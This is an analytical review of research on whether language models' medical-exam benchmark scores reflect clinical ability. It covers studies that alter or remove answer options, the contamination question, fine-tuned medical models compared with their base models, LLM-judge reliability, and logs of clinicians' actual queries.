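*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on questions with medical images from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. Without the images, GPT-5's score fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the NEJM questions and from 86.6% to 82.9% on the JAMA ones. The written case may be enough for a diagnosis, so high scores without the images are less alarming than they seem.

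Gu and colleagues picked 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Some were little more than "What is the diagnosis?" GPT-5 scored 66.3% on these with the image and 37.7% without it, while random guessing would score 20%. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without the image because it usually refused to answer. The researchers point out that refusing may be the better response, although the benchmark counts it as a failure.

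To find out what the models were relying on, the team replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. Without the image, GPT-5's accuracy fell to exactly 20% when all four wrong options were replaced. With the image, the same change raised its accuracy from 66.3% to 90.9%, because the new options were easy to rule out. The drop therefore can't be explained by the questions becoming harder. The original options had apparently helped the model guess, either because it had seen that set before or because the options together suggested what the question was about.

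Some of the other results are weaker. Shuffling the answer options lowered GPT-5's score by 5.7 points (ten questions) without the image and raised it by 4.6 points (eight questions) with the image. Gu and colleagues treat the loss as a sign of reliance on answer position and the gain as probable random variation. Both changes are small for a test of 175 questions. Without the image, shuffling lowered the score of every model they tried, but all the models answered the same questions, so these losses are not independent evidence.

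For the last change, the team replaced the image in each of 40 questions with one that matched a wrong option, which made that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. The team acknowledges that the new images may have been harder to read, and again no doctors took the test.

On Wen and colleagues' text-only questions, most of the larger models kept their answers when the order of the options changed, while the three smaller ones often did not. The smaller models did better at judging answers true or false than at finding the right letter in a new order. Wen and colleagues infer that the smaller models had the medical knowledge but had memorized a shortcut to the answer. They add that this casts doubt on large models too, since developers often train small models on the output of large ones. That extension seems weak, because most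 of the larger models kept their answers when the order changed.

### Taking the options away

Removing the answer options is the most thorough way to eliminate the cues they contain. Lasik and colleagues did this for part of a collection of 38,431 questions from Polish exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory staff. The best of the 21 models they tested, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B, answered 68.0% of the open-ended questions from the doctors' licensing exam correctly and averaged 63.1% across all the exams. Only one other model averaged more than 50%.

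Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, graded these answers. To check its grading, medical experts marked 743 answers from four models. They accepted 220 and the grading model accepted 270, with a kappa of 0.65, so the reported scores may be somewhat too high. Another error lowers the scores, because some exam questions have more than one sensible answer once the options are removed, and the key lists only one.

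Other questions stayed closed but no longer offered ready-made combinations of statements. Instead of choosing an option such as "1, 3 and 4 are true", the model had to list every true statement. Qwen3.5-122B's score on these questions in the doctors' exam fell from 84.0% to 62.8%.

Much of this drop could come from the scoring. A blind guess among five options is right 20% of the time. With four statements there are 15 possible combinations, so a blind guess is right less than 7% of the time. The ready-made combinations in the original also help a candidate who is sure of only two statements work out the others. In the new version, one missed statement makes the whole answer wrong. Polish medical students would surely have scored lower too. The experiment shows that the original format makes the questions easier, but not that models benefit from it more than people do.

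Griot and colleagues cite two tests that went further from the exam format, one with patient interactions and one with free-text questions. Models did poorly compared with medical experts in both. Neither result isolates the effect of the answer options, because a conversation also requires a model to decide what to ask.

Changes unrelated to medicine can raise a model's score. An earlier version of the Polish benchmark included a sample answer in its instructions, and models tended to copy its letter. When Lasik and colleagues removed the sample and restricted the output to valid answers, the medical model Meditron3-70B's average score rose from 16.8% to 55.8%. The Polish model PLLuM-70B went from 16 points behind another Polish model, Bielik-11B, to slightly ahead of it. A low benchmark score can therefore understate what a model knows, and rankings can depend on the instructions and the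 output format.

### Whether the models have seen the questions

Contamination means that test questions, or close copies, were in a model's training data. It could explain why a model does well on an original question and badly on an altered one. The direct way to detect it is to search the training data, but most developers don't publish theirs. Gallifant and colleagues instead searched Dolma, a public collection of about three trillion words and word pieces, as a stand-in for internet text. They looked for eight-word sequences from each question and reported matches for 99.2% of the MedQA test questions and 34.1% of the MedMCQA ones.

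The 99.2% doesn't show how many complete questions Dolma contains. If one matching run of eight words is enough to mark a question as contaminated, an ordinary exam phrase could do it, such as the nine-word "Which of the following is the most likely diagnosis". Longer questions also have more chances to match. A MedQA question of 117 words contains 110 such runs, while a MedMCQA question of 13 words contains six. MedQA is still very likely in the training data of most current models.

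Having a question in the training data also doesn't mean that a model can answer it. OLMo 1.7 7B, which was trained only on Dolma, scored 31.2% on the MedQA questions in this study, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Larger models memorize more, so they may still benefit from having seen the questions.

OLMo's MedQA score also stayed the same when the drug names changed, while its MedMCQA score fell by three points. Gallifant and colleagues think MedQA's heavier contamination probably explains why models' scores fell less on that test. If so, a model may recognize a long question even with a new drug name, and a stable score doesn't prove that the model hasn't seen the test.

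When the training data is secret, researchers can test the model for contamination. Lasik and colleagues used a method that shows a model a test question among reworded copies and checks whether it picks the original more often than expected by chance. For six models, the estimated share of contaminated questions was between about 3% and 27%, and the estimates were no lower for the 2026 exams than for the 2015 exams. Researchers were already testing Llama 3.3 70B in early 2025, so it can't have been trained on the 2026 questions. The method still estimated that 13.5% to 18% of them were contaminated, so estimates of that size evidently include a good deal of noise.

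The contamination estimates also did not match the drops on altered questions. MedGemma-27B had some of the lowest estimates but one of the largest drops, 52 points on the English-language exams. The stricter scoring and unfamiliar formats are more likely causes of that drop than contamination.

The simplest safeguard against memorized answers is a new exam. The Spanish exams of January 2026 came out a month after GPT-5.2, so memorizing them can't explain the model's high score. Its training data probably included similar questions, as a student's revision does. Contamination may well add some points to MedQA scores, and nobody has a good estimate of how many, but it isn't needed to explain why today's models score above 90% on medical exams.

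### Scoring whole cases instead of single questions

An exam item usually asks for one decision, while a patient needs several. In the HLH case, a doctor has to make the diagnosis, look for the trigger, choose a treatment, set the dose and decide what to monitor. If a model gets each of these five steps right 90% of the time, and a mistake on one step makes a mistake on another no more likely, its chance of getting the whole case right is

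0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59

About four in ten patients would be affected by at least one mistake. To handle nine in ten cases without a mistake, the model would need to be 97.9% accurate on each step.

*Large Language Model Performance on Multistep Clinical Cases* (Cha, Zhao and Zong, 2026) tested models on 189 cases from the Chinese medical licensing exam, each with two to four questions, for a total of 473. It counted a case as solved only if the model answered all of its questions correctly. It also calculated how many cases each model would be expected to solve if its mistakes were independent.

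| Model | Single questions correct | Whole cases correct | Whole cases expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.9% | 79.9% | 76.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.6% | 76.2% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.8% | 71.4% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4o | 83.5% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

The models solved about as many cases as multiplying their single-question accuracy predicts, or slightly more. The lower case scores are therefore not evidence that models have particular trouble moving from a diagnosis to a treatment. A doctor who answered 90% of single questions correctly would also be expected to score lower on whole cases. Multiplication also explains why Cha and colleagues found that the gap between the two scores halved from the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model. The smallest answered 74.4% of single questions correctly. With an average of 2.5 questions per case, that predicts about 48% of cases solved, and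 the model solved 48.1%.

The study could not have detected a failure to connect the steps, because it put each question to the model in a separate conversation. In 82.5% of the cases, later questions depended on earlier ones. A model working through such a case in one conversation might base a treatment on its own wrong diagnosis, or might notice the error from a later test result. Either would move the whole-case score away from the multiplied one, but these data don't show in which direction.

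Case-level scoring is still a useful way to present results, because a hospital manager who reads "90%" may not realize that one patient in five received at least one wrong answer.

### Stronger models and the order of models

The drops are generally smaller in better models, though the evidence for 2026 models is thin. The clearest comparison is the "none" experiment on the English-language Polish exam, which tested three sizes of Qwen3.5, a 2026 family of open models. The smallest lost 48 points, the middle one 41 and the largest 32. In the MedQA version, the reasoning models lost 9 and 16 points, while the other models lost 26 or more.

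Progress was smaller on the image questions. Without images, GPT-5 lost 13 points on the NEJM set and the older o3 lost 14. Gu and colleagues found that newer models scored higher under the altered conditions, but they describe the gains as modest. The newest model they tested dates from August 2025, and Lasik and colleagues left out the flagship commercial models, so none of these experiments measures how much the best systems of late 2026 depend on exam cues. The trend suggests that these systems depend on such cues less than GPT-4o did.

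The drops in score mostly didn't change the order of the models. In the MedQA experiment, Spearman's rho between the six models' original and altered scores is 0.81. In the Polish study, rho between the 21 models' average scores on original and altered questions is 0.79, even though MediPhi jumped from 14th place to third. Part of this agreement comes from the wide range of model sizes, since a very large model will outscore a very small one on almost any test. The original and altered rankings also both come from exam questions, so they don't establish which model would answer a clinician best.

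Models with similar scores on the original questions could differ widely on the altered ones. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each answered 63 of the 68 original MedQA questions correctly. When the right answer was "none", DeepSeek-R1 answered 57 correctly and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 40.

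## Experiments with training on medical exam questions

Researchers can also keep the questions the same and change the model. Medical fine-tuning is further training of a general model on medical articles, medical questions or both. A developer shows the model perhaps hundreds of thousands of questions with worked answers and adjusts it so that its answers come closer to those. Developers usually report that the fine-tuned model scores higher on MedQA. If that gain reflects medical skill, the model should also write a better answer when a clinician asks how to treat HLH without offering options. If the training has mostly adapted the model to exams, its written answers may stay the same or get worse.

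### Comparing a medical model with its base

The cleanest test compares a medical model with its base, the general model its developers started from. Both have the same design, size and earlier training, so a difference in their answers should come from the medical training. Developers have often compared their medical models with other models instead, such as a general model of a different size, or given both models a prompt that suited only one.

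*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) compared ten medical models with their base models without these advantages. For each model separately, the researchers tried up to 110 combinations of prompt format and sample questions and kept the best. They counted a win only when the difference was larger than chance would explain. With three sample questions in the prompt, the medical models beat their base models in 12.4% of comparisons on medical knowledge sets such as MedQA and lost in 38.2%. On questions about clinical notes, the medical models won 26.7% and lost 56.7%.

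The team then trained both models in each pair on the question sets. The medical models led by an average of 1.6 points on the knowledge questions but still had no overall lead on the notes. So some of the exam gains developers had reported probably came from the prompt. The study used only closed questions, so it doesn't show how medical training affects written answers.

### Ten points on MedQA and no gain in written answers

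Google's MedGemma, a medical version of its general model Gemma 3, outscores Gemma 3 on exam questions by a margin that is hard to attribute to prompting. In *Fully Open Meditron*, Theimer-Lienhard, El-Amin and colleagues (2026) measured MedQA scores of 76.2% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and 86.1% for the MedGemma built on it. Google reported similar scores: 74.9% for Gemma 3 in the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) and 85.3% for MedGemma in the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026).

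Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL also tested written answers. They used HealthBench, a set of open-ended health conversations in which a language model grades responses against physicians' criteria. They also built their own test, Auto-MOOVE, which draws on MOOVE, a collection of expert-written clinical vignettes for which clinicians compare pairs of answers. In Auto-MOOVE, an LLM judge instead reads two models' answers to the same vignette in random order, scores each from 1 to 5 on nine criteria, and names a winner or a tie. A model's win rate is its share of wins plus half its share of ties, over 12,602 comparisons for each pair of models.

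| Model | MedQA | MedXpertQA | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B (base) | 76.2% | 16.7% | 57.5% |
| The same base with EPFL's medical training | 77.6% | 18.0% | 58.0% |
| MedGemma-27B | 86.1% | 21.9% | 55.9% |

MedGemma scored ten points higher than its base model on MedQA but 1.6 points lower on HealthBench. On Auto-MOOVE, the judge preferred the base model, with a win rate of 52.9%. EPFL's version of Gemma barely improved on MedQA, yet it outscored MedGemma on HealthBench and had a win rate of 58.6% against it.

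MedGemma also beat its base model by five points on MedXpertQA, a much harder closed benchmark that Google lists as outside the range of MedGemma's training data, so the gain does not come only from memorized MedQA questions. The improvement carried over to another exam, but not to written answers. Google has not published the training data, so nobody outside the company can say which part of it had this effect.

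It is less certain that MedGemma's written answers got worse. The 1.6-point gap is small. A second grading by a smaller model found a gap of 3.8 points in the same direction (45.8% against 42.0%), but all these comparisons rely on a language model's judgment. It is safer to conclude that MedGemma gained ten points on MedQA with no improvement in written answers that these tests could detect.

*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) also suggests that medical training makes models rely more on the answer options. The study removed the options from 2,576 exam questions and had a language model grade the free-text answers. Twelve models lost 31.3 points on average, and the two MedGemma models lost the most, 37.6 points for the larger and 40.0 for the smaller. But the study did not test the base Gemma models, so the large drops could be a trait of Gemma. The team accessed both MedGemma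 models through an outside company's service, where the smaller one scored 85.6% on MedQA. That is oddly high, 21 points above Google's own figure of 64.4%.

### What the judge missed

Before using the Auto-MOOVE judge, Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues checked it against 204 human raters who had already compared answers for MOOVE. They used kappa to measure how well each rater agreed with the consensus of the others. The human raters didn't agree much, with an average score of 0.32. The judge scored 0.23, which put it at about the 40th percentile of the raters.

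The judge did worst on safety. On average, human raters scored the answers they preferred 0.76 points higher for harmlessness than the ones they rejected, while the judge's harmlessness scores differed by only 0.03 points. For fairness, the gap was 0.48 points for the raters and 0.03 for the judge. An answer that included a dangerous dose could apparently win if it was otherwise clear and thorough. The team accepts that Auto-MOOVE can't show whether a model is harmless or fair enough to use.

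One published verdict suggests what the judge rewards. A pediatric intensive care doctor in Lausanne asked which blood markers help to predict the outcome of a severe brain injury in a 14-year-old. The judge preferred EPFL's version of Gemma to MedGemma, partly for tailoring its answer to the hospital's laboratory, though the doctor had not mentioned the laboratory. The judge also faulted MedGemma for omitting a marker called neurofilament light chain, then two sentences later credited it for naming that marker.

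Such lapses matter a great deal for a result like 52.9%, but less when the margin is wide, as it was for the Swiss model Apertus-70B. EPFL's training gave it a win rate of 73% to 94% against its own base, depending on which of eight judges compared them.

### Which training questions helped

The strength of the EPFL project is that its training data is public, so the team could remove one part at a time and train again. The corpus has 601,519 examples:

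- 216,719 from eight existing question sets, mostly MedMCQA (182,822) with some MedQA (10,178)
- 214,654 new questions that a language model wrote in the style of those sets
- 145,681 questions based on clinical practice guidelines
- 24,465 new vignettes modelled on MOOVE's training vignettes

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B wrote the new questions and vignettes and, as the teacher model, also wrote the answers used for training. Where a question had an answer key, the team gave the teacher up to eight attempts to match it. Models trained this way are trained to explain an answer as well as choose one. Four physicians reviewed the instructions for generating questions, along with three sample questions and answers for each, so doctors read only a small fraction of the generated material.

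The team deleted training examples that closely matched test questions, but the list of tests it checked against includes neither HealthBench nor MOOVE. The trained models' Auto-MOOVE scores are also somewhat inflated because the models had been trained on vignettes of the same kind, so HealthBench is the more independent test.

Training on the whole corpus raised Apertus-70B's score from 60.6% to 68.6% on MedQA and from 43.7% to 51.9% on HealthBench. When the team left out the eight existing question sets, the MedQA score fell to 65.1% and the HealthBench score fell to 40.2%, below where it was before any medical training. The model's win rate against the base model on Auto-MOOVE also fell, from 79.6% to 73.4%. Training on these sets, most of them exam questions, evidently helped the model write better answers too, which is the best evidence against the view that exam practice improves only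 exam scores.

The result isn't conclusive, because the eight sets removed are not all exams. They include roughly 14,000 health questions like those the public asks, and *Medmarks* describes HealthBench as mostly patient-facing conversations. Those questions, about 6% of the material removed, could account for part of the loss. Leaving out the 214,654 generated questions, almost as many as the eight sets contain, made no difference to the HealthBench score (52.0%) and hardly any to the win rate (78.7%). So more practice in the style of the question sets did not by itself improve written answers. Removing only the exam questions would settle the matter, but the team did not run that experiment.

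### A different teacher

Two other changes to the recipe made exam scores and the quality of written answers diverge much more. In one, the team added a small amount of general, non-medical training data, equal to 10% of a public collection. In the other, they replaced the teacher model, GPT-OSS-120B, with the smaller Qwen3-30B. The HealthBench scores below are lower than those above because a smaller, harsher model graded the answers.

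| Version of Apertus-70B | MedQA | HealthBench | Auto-MOOVE win rate against the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, no medical training | 60.6% | 32.3% | – |
| Standard medical training | 68.6% | 40.1% | 79.6% |
| With some general data added | 71.7% | 32.6% | 57.7% |
| With Qwen3-30B as the teacher | 73.1% | 14.4% | 41.7% |

The three trained versions rank in opposite order on MedQA and HealthBench. The version trained with the Qwen teacher gained 12.5 points on MedQA but lost 18 on HealthBench, and the judge preferred the untrained base model to it. A developer who looked only at MedQA would have picked the worst of the three for answering open questions.

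Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues say the version trained with general data largely keeps the medical gains. That is true of its exam scores, but its HealthBench score is back at the base model's level.

The team doesn't explain why the teacher matters so much, but style is likely part of the reason. A model learns its teacher's writing style as well as its knowledge, and graders may reward long, well-organized answers whatever their medical content. If so, some of the 8-point HealthBench gain from the standard recipe also comes from style. The graders showed no sign of favoring their own model's student, since GPT-OSS-120B, the teacher, gave the trained model a lower win rate than most of the other judges did. Each version also seems to come from a single training run, so differences of a point or two mean little, but an 18-point loss is too large to dismiss for that reason.

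An exam score can also fall while the HealthBench score rises. After the standard training, the European model EuroLLM-22B dropped from 66.6% to 63.2% on MedQA and rose from 43.7% to 46.2% on HealthBench. On Auto-MOOVE, two judges preferred the trained version and a third preferred the base model, so it is unclear whether the model's written answers improved.

### Other medical models and their bases

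In older comparisons, the general models mostly did better. Dorfner, Dada and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of biomedical fine-tuning for large language models*, chose tests that were unlikely to be in the medical models' training data. On case challenges from *JAMA*, the medical model OpenBioLLM-70B scored 66.4% and the general Llama-3-70B-Instruct 65%. Of the smaller models, OpenBioLLM-8B scored 30% on cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and Llama-3-8B-Instruct 64.3%. General models also often did better at summarizing documents and assigning diagnosis codes, and the medical models tended to make things up more. Dorfner and colleagues suggest that letting a general model look up medical documents may work better than retraining it.

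The 34-point gap probably overstates the harm done by medical training. Dorfner and colleagues compared OpenBioLLM-8B with the Instruct version of Llama-3-8B, which Meta had trained further to follow instructions, but Jeong and colleagues list the plain Llama-3-8B as OpenBioLLM-8B's base. If that is correct, the gap also includes the effect of Meta's extra training.

In *Does Biomedical Training Lead to Better Medical Performance?*, an overlapping team (Dada, Koraş and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 medical models and their base models on six tasks, most of them based on patient records. They compared the results with the average gains that earlier work had reported on MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA. Of the eight models with such a gain, five did worse than their base models on the three tasks with short texts. Four of the six that could handle long records did worse on the tasks that used them.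 Med42-70B scored 2.8 points higher than its base model on the exams, but 7.6 points lower on the short tasks and 15.1 lower on the long ones.

Much of the loss came from questions that the patient's record didn't answer, where the correct response was to say so. Med42-70B scored 79 points lower than its base model on these questions. An exam question always has an answer among its options, so practicing on exams doesn't teach a model to respond this way. Clinicians' questions, however, often lack information, as the one about HLH did. Internist.ai 7b, a medical model trained on carefully selected data, improved by 46 points on the same questions, so the loss isn't inevitable.

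Nearly all the gains in this study were in models built on an early and fairly weak version of Mistral. Dada and colleagues infer that newer general models already have what medical training used to add. The EPFL results are consistent with this. Training on the same corpus raised Apertus-70B's HealthBench score by eight points and the stronger Gemma's by half a point.

Some studies rank medical and general models together without comparing each medical model with the base model it was trained from. *LiveMedBench* (2026), which grades answers to clinical cases against rubrics, places specialized medical models below general open ones. In *HIVMedQA*, Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues (2025) found that medical models did not always beat general ones on open-ended questions about HIV care. These rankings are useful for choosing a model, but they can't separate the effect of medical training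 from the quality of the base model.

The more recent pairs in *Medmarks* show more benefit from medical training. *Medmarks* scores models by how often they beat other models, averaged over many benchmarks. On tasks with checkable answers, mostly closed questions, MedGemma-27B scored 0.502 and its base 0.461. Baichuan-M3, a Chinese medical model, was about level with its base, Qwen3-235B, on the checkable tasks (0.598 against 0.603) but clearly ahead on the open-ended ones (0.568 against 0.516). In the EPFL tests, medical training had raised MedGemma's exam scores without improving its written answers, so either can improve without the other.

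## Records of what clinicians ask

Some medical training of language models raises their exam scores without improving their written answers. How much that matters depends on how closely clinicians' questions resemble exam questions. Researchers have been collecting clinicians' questions since the 1980s. At first they asked doctors what questions they had, or followed them through clinics and wrote the questions down. More recently they have analyzed what clinicians type into language models. Each method misses some kinds of question, which is a major reason the records disagree about what clinicians ask most.

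### Questions that come up between patients

In *Information needs in office practice*, Covell, Uman and Manning (1985) studied 47 physicians during half a day of ordinary practice. The physicians raised 269 questions, which were highly specific to the patient's problem. They met only 30% of their information needs during the visit, usually by asking a colleague. Subspecialists mostly asked about other subspecialties, which is an argument for testing a model's knowledge broadly, as exams do.

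Wolters Kluwer, which sells the medical reference UpToDate, summarizes the study in *Information needs in office practice*. The summary gives a rate of about two questions for every three patients, though physicians reported needing an answer only about once a week. If both figures are right, doctors greatly underestimate how often they have questions, and surveys that rely on their estimates will miss most of those questions.

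Ely, Osheroff and colleagues observed 103 family doctors in eastern Iowa for two half days each (*Analysis of questions asked by family doctors regarding patient care*, 1999). An observer stood in the hallway or the doctor's office and noted questions between visits. A letter had asked the doctors to share even fleeting doubts, such as uncertainty about a rash they were calling contact dermatitis. The doctors asked 1,101 questions in total. Excluding questions about patients seen earlier, they asked 3.2 questions for every 10 patients.

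Drug prescribing was the most common topic, at 19%. The most common types of question were about the cause of a symptom, the dose of a drug, and how to manage a disease or finding. Some questions recurred in almost the same words. Doctors asked "What is this rash?" 22 times and whether an infection was viral or bacterial 13 times.

The doctors didn't look for an answer to 64% of their questions while the observer was there. When they did look, they found one 80% of the time and spent a median of one minute on the search. Only two questions led to a formal literature search.

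*Clinical questions raised by clinicians at the point of care* (2014), a systematic review, pooled 7,012 questions from 11 studies in which researchers briefly interviewed clinicians after each patient visit. Of these questions, 34% were about drug treatment and 24% were about possible causes of a symptom or test result. For Iowa and the pooled studies, the last figure in the table is the share of questions that clinicians pursued multiplied by their success rate.

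| Study | Questions per patient | Share pursued | Share answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 office physicians (1985) | about 0.67 | not reported | 30% |
| 103 Iowa family doctors (1999) | 0.32 | 36% | 29% |
| 11 pooled studies (2014) | 0.57 | 51% | about 40% |

Estimates of how many questions clinicians ask per patient are rough. Ely and colleagues cite studies with rates from 0.07 in a private office to 5.8 on a teaching ward, and attribute the range to differences in setting, method and what counted as a question. The share of questions answered varies much less, and the 2014 review notes that it stayed fairly stable even as online references became widely available.

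These older studies help interpret newer logs because they include questions that doctors never looked up. Among the most common types of question, the Iowa doctors routinely looked for answers only to those about drug doses. The 2014 review names lack of time and doubt that a useful answer exists as the main obstacles. A log of typed queries therefore probably contains too many questions with quick answers and too few hard ones. Language models may have reduced this bias, since doctors can now get a reply to almost any question within seconds.

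### Sorting the questions into types

Ely, Osheroff and colleagues (2000), in *A taxonomy of generic clinical questions*, added 295 questions from 49 primary care doctors in Oregon to an existing set and sorted all 1,396 into 64 types. The most common type asked what the drug of choice is for a condition (11%), followed by what causes a symptom (8%) and which test is right for a situation (8%). MedQA items ask the same kinds of question.

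The sorting was only moderately reliable. When 11 people classified the same 100 questions, they agreed 55% of the time, although they agreed more often on five broad areas than on 64 narrow types. The instructions given to the doctors also affected the mix of questions. Iowa doctors, who were free to mention vague doubts, asked about causes of symptoms more often than Oregon doctors, whose instructions mentioned only diagnosis and management.

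Ely and colleagues also distinguish between the question a doctor has about a patient and the question a doctor can look up. To look up the cause of one girl's abdominal pain, a doctor has to ask a general question, such as what causes pain in the lower right abdomen in adolescent girls, which leaves out most of the patient's details. When a clinician types a general question into a language model, the log may therefore show little of the specific problem behind it.

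### Queries on a public comparison site

Wu and colleagues built MedArena, a website for comparing models' answers. By November 2025, 357 credentialed users had cast 1,571 votes on it. More than 84% of those who gave their credentials were physicians, and 62% of clinicians on the site had at least five years of licensed practice. The team sorted the queries into six categories, and the table's last row combines the smallest ones.

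| Kind of query | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge and evidence | about a third | "Is intracranial stenting routinely performed for stroke treatment?" |
| Treatment and guidelines | about a third | "Duration of dual antiplatelet therapy after left coronary artery stenting?" |
| Cases and diagnosis | about a fifth | The next test for a healthy 50-year-old after a first seizure |
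| Communication, documentation and other | the rest | "Explain levothyroxine to a patient" |

Wu and colleagues match MedQA to the first category and conclude that existing benchmarks poorly represent most queries. But nearly all MedQA questions describe a patient, so they are closer to the third category than to the first. The seizure query would look like an exam item if it had four answer options. Knowledge, treatment and cases together make up nearly nine in ten queries, and licensing exams test all three. On this evidence, clinicians' queries differ from exam items more in form than in subject.

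The queries vary widely in form. Some read like a web search, such as "ectatic sigmoid sinus radiology", so the model must infer what the user wants to know about that vein. Others are complete vignettes or requests for a document.

Some users were evidently testing the models. Several queries begin with "Your patient", which treats the model as an exam candidate. A doctor who wanted help with a real case would more likely write "my patient". Most users also submitted only a few votes, so much of the record comes from people trying out a new site.

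Users of the site are asked not to enter information that could identify a patient, because the site passes queries to commercial services that don't comply with HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this restriction excludes complex cases with complete patient information.

The shares are approximate too. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, assigned the categories from their names alone, and the paper reports no human check of the assignments. For example, the query about treating HLH describes a case and asks for a treatment, so it could go in either category. A person might not have done much better, given how often Ely's coders disagreed.

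### Logs from a commercial service in China

*Physician Use of Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 106,942 queries that 989 physicians, most of them in China, sent to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between August 2023 and April 2024. A company in Xiamen gave the physicians free access to the models and kept a log of their queries. Because people in China had few other ways to reach these models, the log probably covers most of what the physicians asked them.

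Only 12% of the queries concerned clinical practice. Another 60% were for research, mostly writing, translation and data analysis, and about a quarter were unrelated to health care. The clinical share was itself largely basic science, such as how iron metabolism relates to a form of cell death. Only 5,821 queries, or 5.4% of the total, were about clinical medicine, drugs or surgery.

Few of the queries seem to describe a patient. Software that searched for identifying details found an age in only 284 of them. Even if all 284 were among the 5,821 clinical queries, about 95% of the clinical queries would contain no age, whereas exam vignettes usually start with the patient's age. The software may have missed some ages, but it would have had to miss a great many for ages to be common in the clinical queries.

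The mix would probably be different elsewhere, since doctors in English-speaking countries have less need for translation. Nearly 46% of the users were under 25, so many were probably students or very new doctors. Of the queries from phones, 26% were clinical, compared with 11% from computers. Qiu and colleagues suggest that clinical questions arise spontaneously, while people do research at a desk.

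In the log, the share of queries related to health care rose from about 60% to 78% over the first 15% of each user's queries and then leveled off. If clinicians on MedArena behave similarly, the few queries that most of them submitted may not resemble what they would ask after months of use.

### Queries inside hospitals

Hospitals have set up private chat systems that staff can use with patient information. *Utilization of a HIPAA-compliant large language model chatbot* (Rader, Rai and colleagues, 2026) examined why staff at Boston Children's Hospital asked for access to one. Among 593 clinicians, 21% mainly wanted to automate administrative work, 17% to write clinical notes and 16% to write patient letters. Only about 8% mainly wanted it for clinical decision support or treatment planning.

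In *ChatGPT Use Among Pediatric Health Care Providers*, respondents could choose several uses for a version of ChatGPT that complied with the privacy law. Of the 270 who answered, 77% would have it draft school or work letters, and 42% would ask it a specific clinical question. Both studies measure intentions, which are a poor substitute for logs of actual use, since a third of the people who received an account in Boston never logged in.

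In the Boston study, GPT-4o chose the same category as one human rater for 64% of a sample and as the other for 68%, while the two raters agreed with each other on 63%. The model was about as reliable as a person, but neither was precise enough for a difference of a few percentage points to be meaningful. A smaller model sorted the MedArena queries.

Queries from actual patient care are available from NYU Langone, a New York health system that gave more than 200 doctors, nurses, researchers and educators exploratory access to a private version of GPT-4. *Health system-wide access to generative artificial intelligence*, by Malhotra, Wiesenfeld and colleagues, describes how NYU Langone made a private OpenAI service widely available to staff. *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* used 100 queries that clinicians there had typed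 into a private GPT system during routine care, with identifying details removed. Twelve physicians rated different systems' answers to these queries.

These clinicians were working rather than trying out models, which avoids one of MedArena's main biases. But 100 queries from one health system are too few to show how common each kind of query is. Removing identifying details can also remove clinically useful ones, such as exact dates.

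*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, a chat window inside Stanford's electronic health record. The user selects a time range and types of data, and the system passes that part of the patient's record to a language model with the query. In the first three months after launch, 1,075 trained users held 23,000 sessions. They most often asked for a summary.

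Summarizing a patient's history, the most common request at Stanford, is largely missing from the MedArena and Iowa collections. MedArena has no named category for it, and the Iowa observers deliberately left out anything a doctor could find in the record. Stanford's mix isn't necessarily more representative, because ChatEHR makes summaries easy, while a website without access to records attracts general questions. Staff had used an earlier Stanford system less for such tasks because they had to copy and paste from the record.

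Shah and colleagues chose the models for ChatEHR partly by their benchmark results, but found benchmarks insufficient for monitoring the chat window, where users can ask for anything. Instead, they collect users' feedback and check summaries against the records. They estimate that the average summary contained 0.73 statements with no support in the record and 1.60 that contradicted it. Medical knowledge alone would not prevent either kind of error.

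### How clinicians' queries differ from exam items

Some queries could be exam questions as they stand, such as one MedArena user's request for the dose of propofol for intubation. But clinicians' queries often differ from exam items in one or more of six ways. None of these studies reports how common each difference is across clinicians' queries in general, except for follow-up turns.

Many queries leave out information that the answer depends on. One MedArena user wrote, "Patient on ceftriaxone and doxycycline for CAP; suggest oral antibiotics for discharge." CAP is pneumonia caught outside the hospital. A safe choice depends on the patient's allergies, kidney function and other drugs. Exam candidates know they can rely on the question writer to mention any of these that matter.

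Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL*, measured how often such gaps arise with a system that turns ordinary questions into searches of a hospital database. Twenty-one health professionals used it across a main study and two pilots. The system asked for clarification on 24.8% of the 161 questions that users composed themselves, but on only 1.8% of the 56 that the researchers had prepared. The most common reason was that the user had not made clear which patients to include.

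The low rate for prepared questions is expected, because the researchers wrote them to be complete. The 24.8% rate is more informative, but it comes from questions about groups of patients, and the rate for treatment questions could be quite different. The rate also depends on the system, which may prompt for an unimportant detail or fail to prompt for an important one.

Clinicians sometimes have the missing information and choose not to enter it. In the pediatric survey, 84% of respondents would feel comfortable entering a diagnosis into a privacy-compliant ChatGPT, but only 37% would enter whole notes from a patient's chart. A benchmark built from MedArena queries would therefore be a good test of how models handle sparse questions, but it would understate how much information a model has when a hospital connects the model to the patient's record.

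The answers to other questions depend entirely on the patient. The correct answer to "What is this rash?" could have been different each time an Iowa doctor asked it. A question such as "What was her blood potassium concentration?", which the Iowa observers excluded, requires little medical knowledge, but someone has to find the right entry in the record. Summarizing a record requires both searching and medical knowledge, because the model has to find facts in several years of notes and judge which matter for the next visit.

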